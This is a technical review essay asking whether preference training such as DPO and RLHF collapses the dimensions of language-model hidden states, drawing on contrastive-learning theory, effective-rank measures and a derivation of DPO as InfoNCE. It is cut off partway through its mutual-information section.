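# Does preference optimization collapse the dimensions of a model's representations?

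## What would it mean for preference training to collapse dimensions?

Preference training is the stage of making a chat model in which developers adjust a language model toward responses that people prefer. A paid annotator, or often another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a loss function turns many such picks into changes to the network's weights. In representation collapse, a failure known from networks trained on unlabelled images, the vectors that a network computes for different inputs vary in only a few of the available directions. Researchers don't yet know whether preference training causes the same failure in language models, or whether the failure would explain two side effects of alignment.

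One side effect is less varied answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled sixteen answers per prompt from the open Olmo 3 models and found that the finished chat models' answers were much more similar in meaning than the base model's. The other side effect is overconfidence. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues asked five base models and their aligned versions 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after alignment. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

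Both effects already have proposed explanations. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists synthetic training data, alignment itself and too little variety in the data as suspected causes of the sameness. For the overconfidence, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work on reward models that favour confident responses whether or not they are right. Collapsed representations would be a different kind of cause, inside the network. Collapse is suspected because contrastive training does lose dimensions, and *InfoPO* (2025) derives DPO, a widely used preference loss, as a special case of InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. That is a reason to look for collapse in preference training, but its networks, data and starting points all differ from those of contrastive training.

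### The training stages and their losses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network computes a hidden state, a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, where $d$ is typically a few thousand. The last layer's hidden state matters most for the question of collapse, because the model computes its prediction directly from it. A matrix $W$, the unembedding, has one row per token in the vocabulary. The product $Wh$ gives every token a score, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Every prediction therefore depends on only $d$ numbers, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If hidden states varied along only five directions, the logits could vary along at most five, so a collapse inside the network could narrow its output.

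Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to assign each response a higher log-probability. Preference training then uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing).

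To learn from such pairs, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to preferences. The popular choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is a score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

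$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

A reward model is a network that learns $r$ by minimizing this loss. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a linear layer, which outputs a single number, on top of the final transformer layer (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model.

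Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the policy (the distribution over responses) that solves the RLHF problem exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,/\,Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over all possible responses, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference between two responses to one prompt. What remains is a Bradley–Terry loss on the language model's own log-probabilities. Write $g(y)$ for the log-probability of response $y$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

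$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w)-\beta\,g(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Only a difference enters either loss. Add the same amount to the scores of both responses and the loss stays exactly where it was.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't use preferences. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or a program passes its tests. In the open Olmo 3 and Tülu 3.1 recipes, RLVR follows DPO, so comparing a finished chat model with its base model mixes the effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR, which can oppose each other. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the Tülu stages separately and found that the effective rank of the hidden states rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR.

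### Counting the dimensions in use

Effective rank puts a number on how many dimensions a set of vectors uses. Take one hidden state for each of many inputs, subtract the mean, and compute the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances along $d$ perpendicular axes. Dividing each by their sum gives its share of the total variance, $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

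$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The result lies between 1, when all the variance is on one axis, and $d$, when every axis has the same variance.

A drop in effective rank alone doesn't show whether the variance grew along one direction or shrank along others. For example, a four-dimensional representation with eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1) has an effective rank of 4. If the variance on the first axis grows to 9, the effective rank falls to about 2.3, even though the other three axes vary exactly as much as before. If the variance on two axes instead shrinks to 0.01, the effective rank falls to about 2.1. In this case two dimensions are nearly gone, because the spread along them is a tenth of what it was and a little noise would hide it.

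Other measures sort the cases differently. Plain rank counts all eigenvalues above zero, even extremely small ones, as *VNE* (2023) notes, and it is never smaller than the effective rank. Stable rank here equals the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, so a single dominant direction lowers it sharply. Gowda and Mittal (2026) report it alongside effective rank in *Representations Have Trajectories*. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) collects several more definitions, including the number of axes that together explain 99 percent of the variance. Some use a relative threshold and others an absolute one.

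| Eigenvalues | Plain rank | Effective rank from eigenvalues | Effective rank from singular values | Stable rank | Axes for 99% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

The 99 percent rule's apparent advantage is luck. The first two axes of the last spectrum hold 99.01 percent of the variance, so a slightly stricter threshold would have given a higher count.

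Singular values have their own column because the name RankMe covers two different calculations. The original version, in *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), normalizes the singular values of the raw matrix of vectors. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes a lopsided spectrum more even, so this version gives 3.5 instead of 2.3. Li, Agrawal and colleagues give the formula with eigenvalues. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by computing RankMe and a covariance effective rank as separate measures.

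Centring makes at least as much difference, because without it a shift of the whole cloud can be mistaken for a loss of dimensions. If the healthy cloud, with eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1), moves about 2.8 units along the first axis, its covariance does not change. Without centring, however, the squared length of the shift adds 8 to the first eigenvalue, so the spectrum becomes (9, 1, 1, 1) and the effective rank drops from 4 to 2.3.

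The measurement also depends on the layer and the inputs. A thousand prompts about cooking will probably spread over fewer directions than a thousand prompts on varied topics, and the rank can never exceed the number of inputs. Garrido and colleagues, who used 25,600 samples, warn that their measure is for comparing runs of the same training method, not different methods. The rank can also drop temporarily during training. Among 4,084 training runs on small synthetic problems, Gowda and Mittal found 187 in which the stable rank fell to 1.5 or below and later recovered. Of these, 83 percent reached a very low training loss, compared with 27 percent of all other runs. A low rank at a single checkpoint may therefore be a temporary drop in a run that trains well.

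Even a lasting fall in effective rank may not mean that information is lost, because a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested Pythia-1B, a small open model, on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they deleted the ten directions of highest variance from its representations, accuracy barely changed (0.838 before, 0.849 after). When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.225, roughly what guessing would give. The (9, 1, 1, 1) kind of change may therefore be harmless, but a decay in the small eigenvalues could do real damage while barely changing the effective rank.

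### Five meanings of "collapse"

Papers on alignment use the word "collapse", or words close to it, for at least five things.

| Meaning | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete collapse | Every input gets the same vector | Total variance across inputs |
| Dimensional collapse | Vectors differ, but only along a few axes | Spectrum of the centred covariance |
| Shift of the mean | All hidden states move by a common vector | Average displacement between two checkpoints |
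| Falling probability of training responses | The chosen response becomes less likely while its margin over the rejected one grows | Log-probabilities before and after training |
| Loss of output diversity | Several answers to one prompt resemble each other | Similarity among sampled answers |

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, distinguished complete from dimensional collapse in image networks. Their contrastively trained network kept different images apart, so it had avoided complete collapse, but several of its 128 embedding dimensions had a variance near zero. In theory, a network can also approach complete collapse without dimensional collapse. If a cloud of points shrinks evenly toward a single point, the shares $p_i$ stay the same, so the effective rank stays at 4. A check for complete collapse therefore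 has to look at the total variance.

Shifting the mean does not change the centred spectrum, as in the example of the four-dimensional cloud. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, call such a shift a common-mode offset when all positions in both chosen and rejected responses share it. They compute it as the average difference between the final hidden states of the trained model and those of the base model. In extreme cases the model ends up repeating one token forever, but the offset can also be present without visible harm. When they trained Llama-2-7B with ordinary DPO, tripling the training budget roughly tripled the offset's length, but at most 3 percent of samples were repetitive or nearly empty.

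Training can lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses without any change in rank, because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in their log-probabilities. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 20 and that of the rejected response by 60. The difference is 40, which multiplied by $\beta$ gives 4, so the loss falls from 0.69 at the start to about 0.02. Raising the chosen response by 20 and lowering the rejected one by 20 would give the same loss. The first outcome is called likelihood displacement, and *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that DPO reduces agreement with both chosen and rejected responses.

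Output diversity is the easiest of the five to confuse with dimensional collapse, partly because the Vendi score, a common measure of diversity, applies the same entropy formula as effective rank to the similarities among sampled answers. But effective rank describes how hidden states differ across inputs, whereas output diversity describes how repeated samples differ for the same prompt. A model could have hidden states of full rank and still give each prompt a single near-certain answer. For example, if two tokens have logits 0.5 apart, the likelier one has a probability of 62 percent against the other. Multiplying the unembedding by ten raises that probability to 99.3 percent. The outputs become less varied and more confident, but the hidden states and every rank computed from them stay the same.

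Preference training can produce such sharpening without a geometric cause. Suppose that 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and that the reference model gives the two equally often. The Bradley–Terry score difference for a 60:40 split is $\ln 1.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the optimal policy answers A 98 percent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this argument in general form and attributes both lost diversity and high confidence to this mechanism.

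A lack of variety in the samples also doesn't prove that the model has lost the capacity for it. After collecting about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) concludes that the models can write novel poems but mostly don't. That finding covers only poems, and training can reduce capacity too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of cultural-value questions and found that the models also became worse at arguing the other side on request, largely because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side. Fine-tuning the models only to identify that answer restored much of their ability to argue for it. The distinction may have survived in the network, or the extra training may have taught it again.

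## How does contrastive learning lose dimensions?

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images through a matching task. A program distorts every image twice, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours and blurring it. The network turns each distorted version, or view, into a vector, the embedding $z$, and training rewards it when the two views of one image end up closer to each other than to views of other images. InfoNCE is the standard loss for this task. In the form that Jing and colleagues use, it is

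$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \log\frac{e^{-|z_i-z_i'|^2/2}}{e^{-|z_i-z_i'|^2/2}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-|z_i-z_j|^2/2}}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the embeddings of two matching views, and the $z_j$ are embeddings of other images, called negatives. The fraction is a softmax, so we can read it as the probability of picking the correct match. Practical versions usually scale every embedding to length one and replace the negative squared distance with the cosine similarity divided by a temperature. The temperature is a small constant, such as 0.1, that sharpens the softmax.

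A gradient step on one term of this loss moves $z_i$ toward its match and away from a weighted average of the negatives, with the nearest negatives weighted most. Both movements are proportional to one minus the probability of the correct match, so they shrink as the match becomes easier to identify.

Attraction alone would put every image at the same point, but the negatives make the loss high there. If a batch offers one match and 255 negatives and all embeddings are identical, picking the match is a guess among 256 candidates, and the loss per image is $\ln 256$, or about 5.5. A single dimension is enough to remove nearly all of that loss. If the images are 10 units apart along a line, with both views of each image at the same point, the nearest negatives contribute only $e^{-50}$ each, and the loss is practically zero. Embeddings of length one can't spread out like this, so using more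 directions does lower their loss, but the benefit shrinks once the matches are easy.

Jing and colleagues found the collapsed embedding dimensions in SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. Its encoder, a ResNet-50 image network, produces a representation of 2,048 numbers, and a small network called the projector turns this into the 128-number embedding that enters the loss. After training, users discard the projector and keep the representation. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on the ImageNet photo collection for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and also plotted the singular values of the representation's covariance matrix. The representation kept its dimensions when the network had a projector and lost some of them without one.

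### Noise that outweighs the data

To find out why, Jing and colleagues analysed a network small enough to solve on paper. It consists of one matrix, $z=Wx$, and the views differ from the original images by random noise. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at the rate

$$\dot W = WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of the differences between images, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is the covariance of the differences between two views of the same image. Both weight the differences by softmax probabilities. Differences between images make the model's weights grow because the loss pushes different images apart, and differences between views make them shrink because the loss pulls views of the same image together.

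If $X$ stays fixed, then $W(t)=W(0)\,e^{Xt}$, so the weights along an eigenvector of $X$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ change by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$. For example, if $\hat\Sigma_0$ is 1 along each of two directions and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is 0.5 along the first and 1.5 along the second, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5. By $t=10$, the weights along the first direction have grown 148-fold and those along the second have shrunk to 0.7 percent of their initial size. The embedding now contains almost nothing of the second direction, although the images still differ along it as much as before.

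A simulation with a 16-by-16 weight matrix was consistent with this. Adding strong noise to half of the input directions made singular values of the matrix vanish.

The proof assumes a fixed $X$, but in real training the softmax weights inside $X$ change along with $W$. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that it is also less clear in a deep network what counts as noise exceeding the data. This kind of loss is also partly intended. The designers of the task shift the colours of the views so that the network will ignore colour, which means losing a direction.

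### Why small singular values stay small

Deep networks also lose dimensions without strong noise, through a second mechanism that needs at least two layers. Let the embedding be $z=W_2W_1x$, and let the noise be weak enough that every eigenvalue of $X$ is positive. A single-layer network would keep all its dimensions in this case.

Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Jing and colleagues prove that the two layers align during training, meaning that the directions in which the first layer's output is stretched become the directions along which the second layer stretches its input. The reason is that $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ stays constant while both matrices keep growing. The constant difference becomes negligible, so the two products end up with the same eigenvectors. After that, each pair of singular values evolves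 by itself:

$$\dot\sigma_1=\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,(v^\top Xv),\qquad \dot\sigma_2=\sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,(v^\top Xv)$$

The vector $v$ is the pair's input direction. Each layer's singular value grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other layer's, so large pairs grow faster than small ones.

For example, two directions with $v^\top Xv=1$ might start at 0.5 and 0.1 in both layers. At $t=1.5$, the first has reached 1.0 in both layers and the second only 0.1015. The embedding depends on the product of the two layers, so the stretching factor rises from 0.25 to 1 for the first direction and from 0.01 to 0.0103 for the second. The ratio between them rises from 25 to 97. In a single-layer network, both directions would have grown by the same percentage, so the ratio would have stayed at 25.

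In this example, the weak direction barely grows, but no direction shrinks. The weak direction may also have limited time to grow, because $X$ gets smaller as the matches become easy. Jing and colleagues call the result low-rank, but the equations produce a very uneven spectrum in which no singular value is exactly zero.

The simulations showed the same pattern, with the lowest few singular values staying far below the rest. Adding layers made the collapse worse, and it also occurred with ReLU units, a common nonlinearity, between the layers.

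The effect doesn't depend on InfoNCE either. *WERank* (Saheb Pasand, Moravej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the toy experiment with other training methods, including VICReg, whose loss penalizes embedding dimensions that are correlated or have little variance. With two layers, that penalty on the output did not stop the earlier layer from losing rank. The second mechanism therefore looks like a property of gradient descent on stacked layers. Preference training also uses gradient descent on stacked layers, but it starts from a pretrained network whose large singular values have already grown.

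### Rank can also rise in steps

If weak directions grow slowly, a network that starts with tiny weights should gain dimensions over time, strongest first. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, found exactly this. Their theory covers a linear network with a simplified loss from Barlow Twins, a method that asks each embedding dimension to agree between two views and to be uncorrelated with the other dimensions. When the network's weights line up with the data, the loss separates into one term per direction:

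$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_j\big(1-\gamma_j s_j^2\big)^2$$

The number $\gamma_j$ expresses how strongly matching views vary together along direction $j$, and $s_j$ is the network's singular value for that direction. From a small starting value, $s_j$ stays close to zero until about the time

$$t_j=\frac{-\ln\big(s_j(0)^2\,\gamma_j\big)}{8\gamma_j}$$

and then quickly rises to its final value. With a starting value of 0.001, a direction with $\gamma_j=1$ arrives at $t=1.7$, one with $\gamma_j=0.5$ at 3.6 and one with $\gamma_j=0.1$ only at about 20. Each arrival lowers the loss by one and adds one dimension to the embedding.

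ResNet-50 networks trained on STL-10, a small image dataset, gained dimensions in clear steps with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg when the initial weights were small. The same steps appeared in hidden layers. With ordinary initial weights, the steps were blurrier and the networks sometimes gained several dimensions at once, but eigenvalues still moved one after another from a low band to a high band. The evidence for SimCLR, which uses InfoNCE, is purely experimental because the exact solution applies only to the Barlow Twins model. Steps were not immediately visible with BYOL, a method without negatives.

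This contradicts Jing and colleagues less than it seems to, because in both accounts strong directions grow before weak ones. The accounts differ on the end of training. The simplified Barlow Twins loss penalizes every missing dimension until the embedding has full rank, whereas the InfoNCE gradient can vanish while weak directions are still small. A low rank halfway through training may therefore mean that weak directions are still growing and no dimensions have been lost.

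### What the projector does

The projector has a large effect on how useful the representation is. Jing and colleagues measured this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation. On ImageNet, the probe reached 66.5 percent accuracy after SimCLR training with a two-layer projector, 61.1 percent with a single linear layer as the projector, and 51.5 percent with no projector.

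Since their theory predicts that a linear projector becomes low-rank anyway, they tried replacing it with a fixed rule. Their method, DirectCLR, applies the loss only to a fixed part of the 2,048-number representation. It reached 62.7 percent accuracy, and the full representation kept its dimensions. When they instead picked a random subset at every step, accuracy fell to 43.0 percent. They concede that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector protects the representation.

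*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely where dimensions are lost. It compared singular values in networks with and without a projector on three image datasets. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer lost dimensions, but the layer just before it had almost the same spectrum as in the network with a projector. With a projector, the low singular values appeared in the projector's last layer. Dimensions are thus lost mainly in the layer that feeds the loss function, and when that layer belongs to a projector, users discard it after training. A language model has no projector to discard after DPO, so the layers nearest the loss function are the ones to check.

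Low-rank output can arise in several ways, so the output alone doesn't identify the cause. In a linear analysis, Manna and colleagues show that a direction can disappear because the last layer's weights shrink, because the last layer depends on directions that the previous layer suppresses, or because the incoming data barely vary along it. They argue that low-rank output need not come from low-rank weights in lower layers.

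Repairing the spectrum improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers added a penalty that keeps the last layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal, so that it can't flatten any output direction. Without a projector, the penalty raised the singular values across the encoder's output, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories) rose only from 52.8 to 53.1 percent. Using a projector instead of the penalty gave 56.3 percent. The penalty may have repaired the spectrum only in part, but the projector's benefit probably goes beyond preserving dimensions. Across all their comparisons, the penalty raised accuracy by 0 to 1.2 percentage points, and some differences of that size could be due to chance.

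### Matching without negatives

BYOL and SimSiam are Siamese methods that drop the negatives. They only train the network to predict the embedding of one view of an image from the embedding of another. A network that gives every image the same vector does this perfectly, so complete collapse is a global minimum of the loss. In practice, these methods still learn useful representations.

SimSiam and BYOL do so by treating the two views differently. A small extra network, the predictor, transforms one view's embedding before the comparison. A stop-gradient makes training treat the other view's embedding as a fixed target, so training moves the prediction toward the target but not the reverse. SimSiam computes the target with the current weights, while BYOL uses a slowly updated average of past weights.

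A one-dimensional example shows why both parts matter. Let the encoder multiply its input by $w$ and the predictor multiply the result by $p$. Give the images a variance of 1 and let each view add independent noise of variance $\nu$. Gradient descent on half the squared prediction error, with the stop-gradient in place, gives

$$\dot w = p\,\big(1-p(1+\nu)\big)\,w$$

As long as $p$ lies between 0 and $1/(1+\nu)$, the weight grows. For $\nu=0.2$ the cases compare as follows.

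| Training set-up | Rate of change of $w$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with $p=0.5$ and stop-gradient | $+0.2\,w$ | Grows |
| Predictor with $p=0.5$, no stop-gradient | $-0.5\,w$ | Shrinks toward zero |
| Stop-gradient, no predictor ($p=1$) | $-0.2\,w$ | Shrinks toward zero |

Without the stop-gradient, the easiest way to reduce the error is to shrink both sides. Without a predictor, the noise makes the prediction too large on average, so training keeps shrinking $w$. A predictor that scales its input down lets the encoder weight $w$ grow. As $p$ moves toward $1/(1+\nu)$, $w$ levels off at a value above zero. The constant solution still exists, but training moves away from it.

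Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explain why the one-dimensional analysis also applies to real embeddings, whose many dimensions could interfere with one another. In their linear model, the predictor's eigenvectors align with those of the correlation matrix of its inputs, after which each direction evolves separately. Weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) and BYOL's averaged target both help this alignment, though each has a drawback. In the example above, weight decay would subtract a fixed fraction of $w$ per unit of time, eliminating any direction that grows by a smaller fraction.

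Based on this theory, Tian and colleagues computed BYOL's predictor directly from the correlation matrix instead of learning it. On STL-10, this reached 76.77 percent accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 74.51 percent for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent. This is decent evidence that the predictor's contribution is alignment. *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2024) assumes a linear, symmetric predictor and applies the same decomposition to I-JEPA, a method that predicts the representations of hidden image patches.

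A model can avoid complete collapse and still lose some dimensions. In the example, a direction with a small $p$ grows slowly, much like the weak directions in the two-layer network. Saheb Pasand and colleagues point out that BYOL and SimSiam have no explicit safeguard against dimensional collapse. They added a penalty for low-rank weights to BGRL, a version of BYOL for graphs such as citation networks. Accuracy rose from 81.47 to 82.44 percent on the CiteSeer dataset and from 89.41 to 89.54 percent on Cora, but both gains are smaller than the reported standard deviations.

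### Learning rates that are too large

All the theory so far assumes very small training steps, but real training takes larger ones. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2025) argues that these larger steps can themselves cause collapse. It first shows that the gradient of InfoNCE is zero when all embeddings are identical or lie on one line through the origin. Gradient descent that lands exactly on such a stationary point will stay there.

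A zero gradient doesn't prove that these points are local optima, as the paper calls them. If all embeddings coincide and both views of one image move together away from the rest, the two views match as well as before and their negatives are further away, so the loss falls. Even a tiny disturbance of this kind would therefore start the embeddings moving apart. This leaves unexplained how training could end up near such a point.

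They simulated the repulsion alone, using 50 random points in 50 dimensions with the two views of each image already merged. They then ran gradient descent on InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the points spread out and their singular values became more even. At a learning rate of 1, the mean of the points shifted a long way, their variance shrank and they collapsed onto a single line. The researchers think the repulsion overshoots. In practice, InfoNCE compares the points' angles from the origin, so if large steps push all the points far to one side, their angles become similar even if the points haven't moved closer together.

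The paper also derives a safe range of learning rates, centred on half the temperature. The derivation incorrectly rewrites an expression of the form $1-(2\eta/\tau)c$ as $(1-2\eta/\tau)c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tau$ the temperature and $c$ a factor that depends on the embeddings. The proposed range is therefore unproven, although the simulation does not depend on this derivation.

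The evidence in real networks is less direct. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón trained image networks at learning rates from 0.1 to 10, and at 10 the accuracy of the standard contrastive methods broke down. Their own method, which adds a term that pulls labelled images toward fixed, mutually perpendicular vectors, one per class, lost much less accuracy. Collapse plausibly explains the breakdown, but a learning rate of 10 can ruin training in other ways. SimCLR also lost embedding dimensions under its standard recipe, which trains it well, so oversized steps are at most one of several causes.

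### Which features disappear

Counting the surviving dimensions tells us little about what they contain. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways a network can miss a useful feature. Class collapse occurs in supervised contrastive learning, which treats different images with the same label as matches. The network loses features that don't help to tell the labels apart. If the labels are "dog" and "cat", for instance, it may stop distinguishing fluffy dogs from smooth-haired ones. Feature suppression occurs without labels, when the network learns an easy but irrelevant feature instead of a harder one that matters.

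Class collapse limits the rank of the embeddings. If every image in a class maps to the same point, 20 classes give only 20 points, which span at most 19 dimensions once the mean is removed. Preference data are also labeled, as chosen or rejected, so class collapse is the closer of the two parallels to preference optimization.

Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using only the dataset's 20 broad categories as labels, and tested whether a linear classifier could recover the 100 finer categories from the embeddings. Accuracy on the finer categories rose for about 200 epochs, to around 80 percent for some of them, and then fell. Accuracy on the broad categories never dropped. The network had learned the finer distinctions and then lost them, so too little training can't explain the low final accuracy.

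Xue and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, some solutions that minimize the loss still separate the subclasses in test data, whereas the one with the smallest weights merges them. They conjecture that gradient descent tends toward simple solutions like this one. If they are right, predicting collapse requires knowing which solution training reaches, as well as the form of the loss.

The tested remedy adds an unsupervised contrastive loss, which trains the network to keep individual images apart. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on the finer categories from 26.11 to 41.37 percent.

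To study feature suppression, the researchers gave images an extra channel of random bits, which make an image easy to identify but are unrelated to what it shows. With two random bits added to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a very narrow network classified 86.73 percent of the images correctly. A network 32 times as wide, with a correspondingly larger embedding, reached 97.65 percent. According to their linear theory, this happens because when the embedding has too few dimensions for every feature, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the features with the most variance, whether or not they are useful.

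Adding dimensions to the embedding doesn't always help. If the distortions blur the useful feature but leave many irrelevant ones intact, the smallest-weight solution drops the useful feature however many dimensions are available. In an experiment with handwritten digits and 15 random bits, a larger embedding did not solve the problem. Effective rank could fail to show this loss at all, because the random bits can fill the dimensions that the digits would have used.

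## Are preference losses contrastive losses?

The Bradley–Terry and DPO losses are contrastive losses in form, since one line of algebra shows that each is InfoNCE with a single negative. But this equivalence covers only the last step of the computation, where two scores enter a softmax. Contrastive learning loses dimensions in ways that depend on how the network produces those scores, and preference training produces them differently.

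### One positive and one negative

For a match with score $s_+$ and one negative with score $s_-$, InfoNCE is the negative logarithm of a two-way softmax. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_+}$ gives

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_-}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_+-s_-)}}=-\log\sigma(s_+-s_-)$$

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry loss when $s_+$ and $s_-$ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and the DPO loss when they are $\beta g(y_w)$ and $\beta g(y_l)$. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares the Bradley–Terry formula with InfoNCE in this way, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues do the same for DPO.

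Any two-way classifier trained with cross-entropy has this form, including one that picks the spam out of two emails, so the identity is less informative than it looks. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives DPO as ordinary classification with the chosen response as the correct class. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a two-class softmax.

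A more informative derivation also explains why DPO scores a response by a log-probability ratio. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine $K$ responses to one prompt. One comes from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ and the others come from the reference model, and the task is to find the ideal one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is response $i$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$. If $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\alpha}$, this probability is a softmax over the rewards. Training the policy's own log-ratios to reproduce it gives a loss called InfoNCA:

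$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\,\log\frac{e^{\beta g(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta g(y_j)}}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the first fraction becomes one for the best response and zero for the rest. With $K=2$, the loss then reduces to the DPO loss. If annotators disagree in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the limit isn't necessary, because their votes average out to the first fraction at $\alpha=1$.

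*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) derives DPO in a related way, treating the rejected response as a noise sample that helps estimate the normalizing constant. Both derivations assume that the noise comes from a known distribution, but real data often violate this assumption. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of about 64,000 prompts, various language models wrote the four responses to each prompt and GPT-4 rated them. The Bradley–Terry assumption still justifies DPO on such data, but the contrastive derivations no longer do.

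### The mutual-information account

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, by Lv, Sun and colleagues, argues that RLHF and DPO maximize mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. InfoNCE on images provides a lower bound on the mutual information between two views, so if this is right, preference training and contrastive training share a purpose as well as a formula.

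Their argument starts from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which holds for any function $T$, the critic:

$$I\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{product}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

Joint draws are pairs that belong together, and product draws combine the two variables independently. A critic $T$ that gives high values to joint draws and low values to product draws tightens the bound. Lv and colleagues suppose that chosen responses come from one model, $\pi_c$, and rejected responses from another, $\pi_r$. They use chosen responses as the joint draws and an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses as the product draws. With one chosen and one rejected response, the bound becomes $\log\sigma(T_w-T_l)$ up to a constant, where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the critic's values for the chosen and rejected responses. This is the Bradley–Terry objective if $T$ is a reward model, and it looks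 like DPO if $T$ is a log-ratio of two language models.

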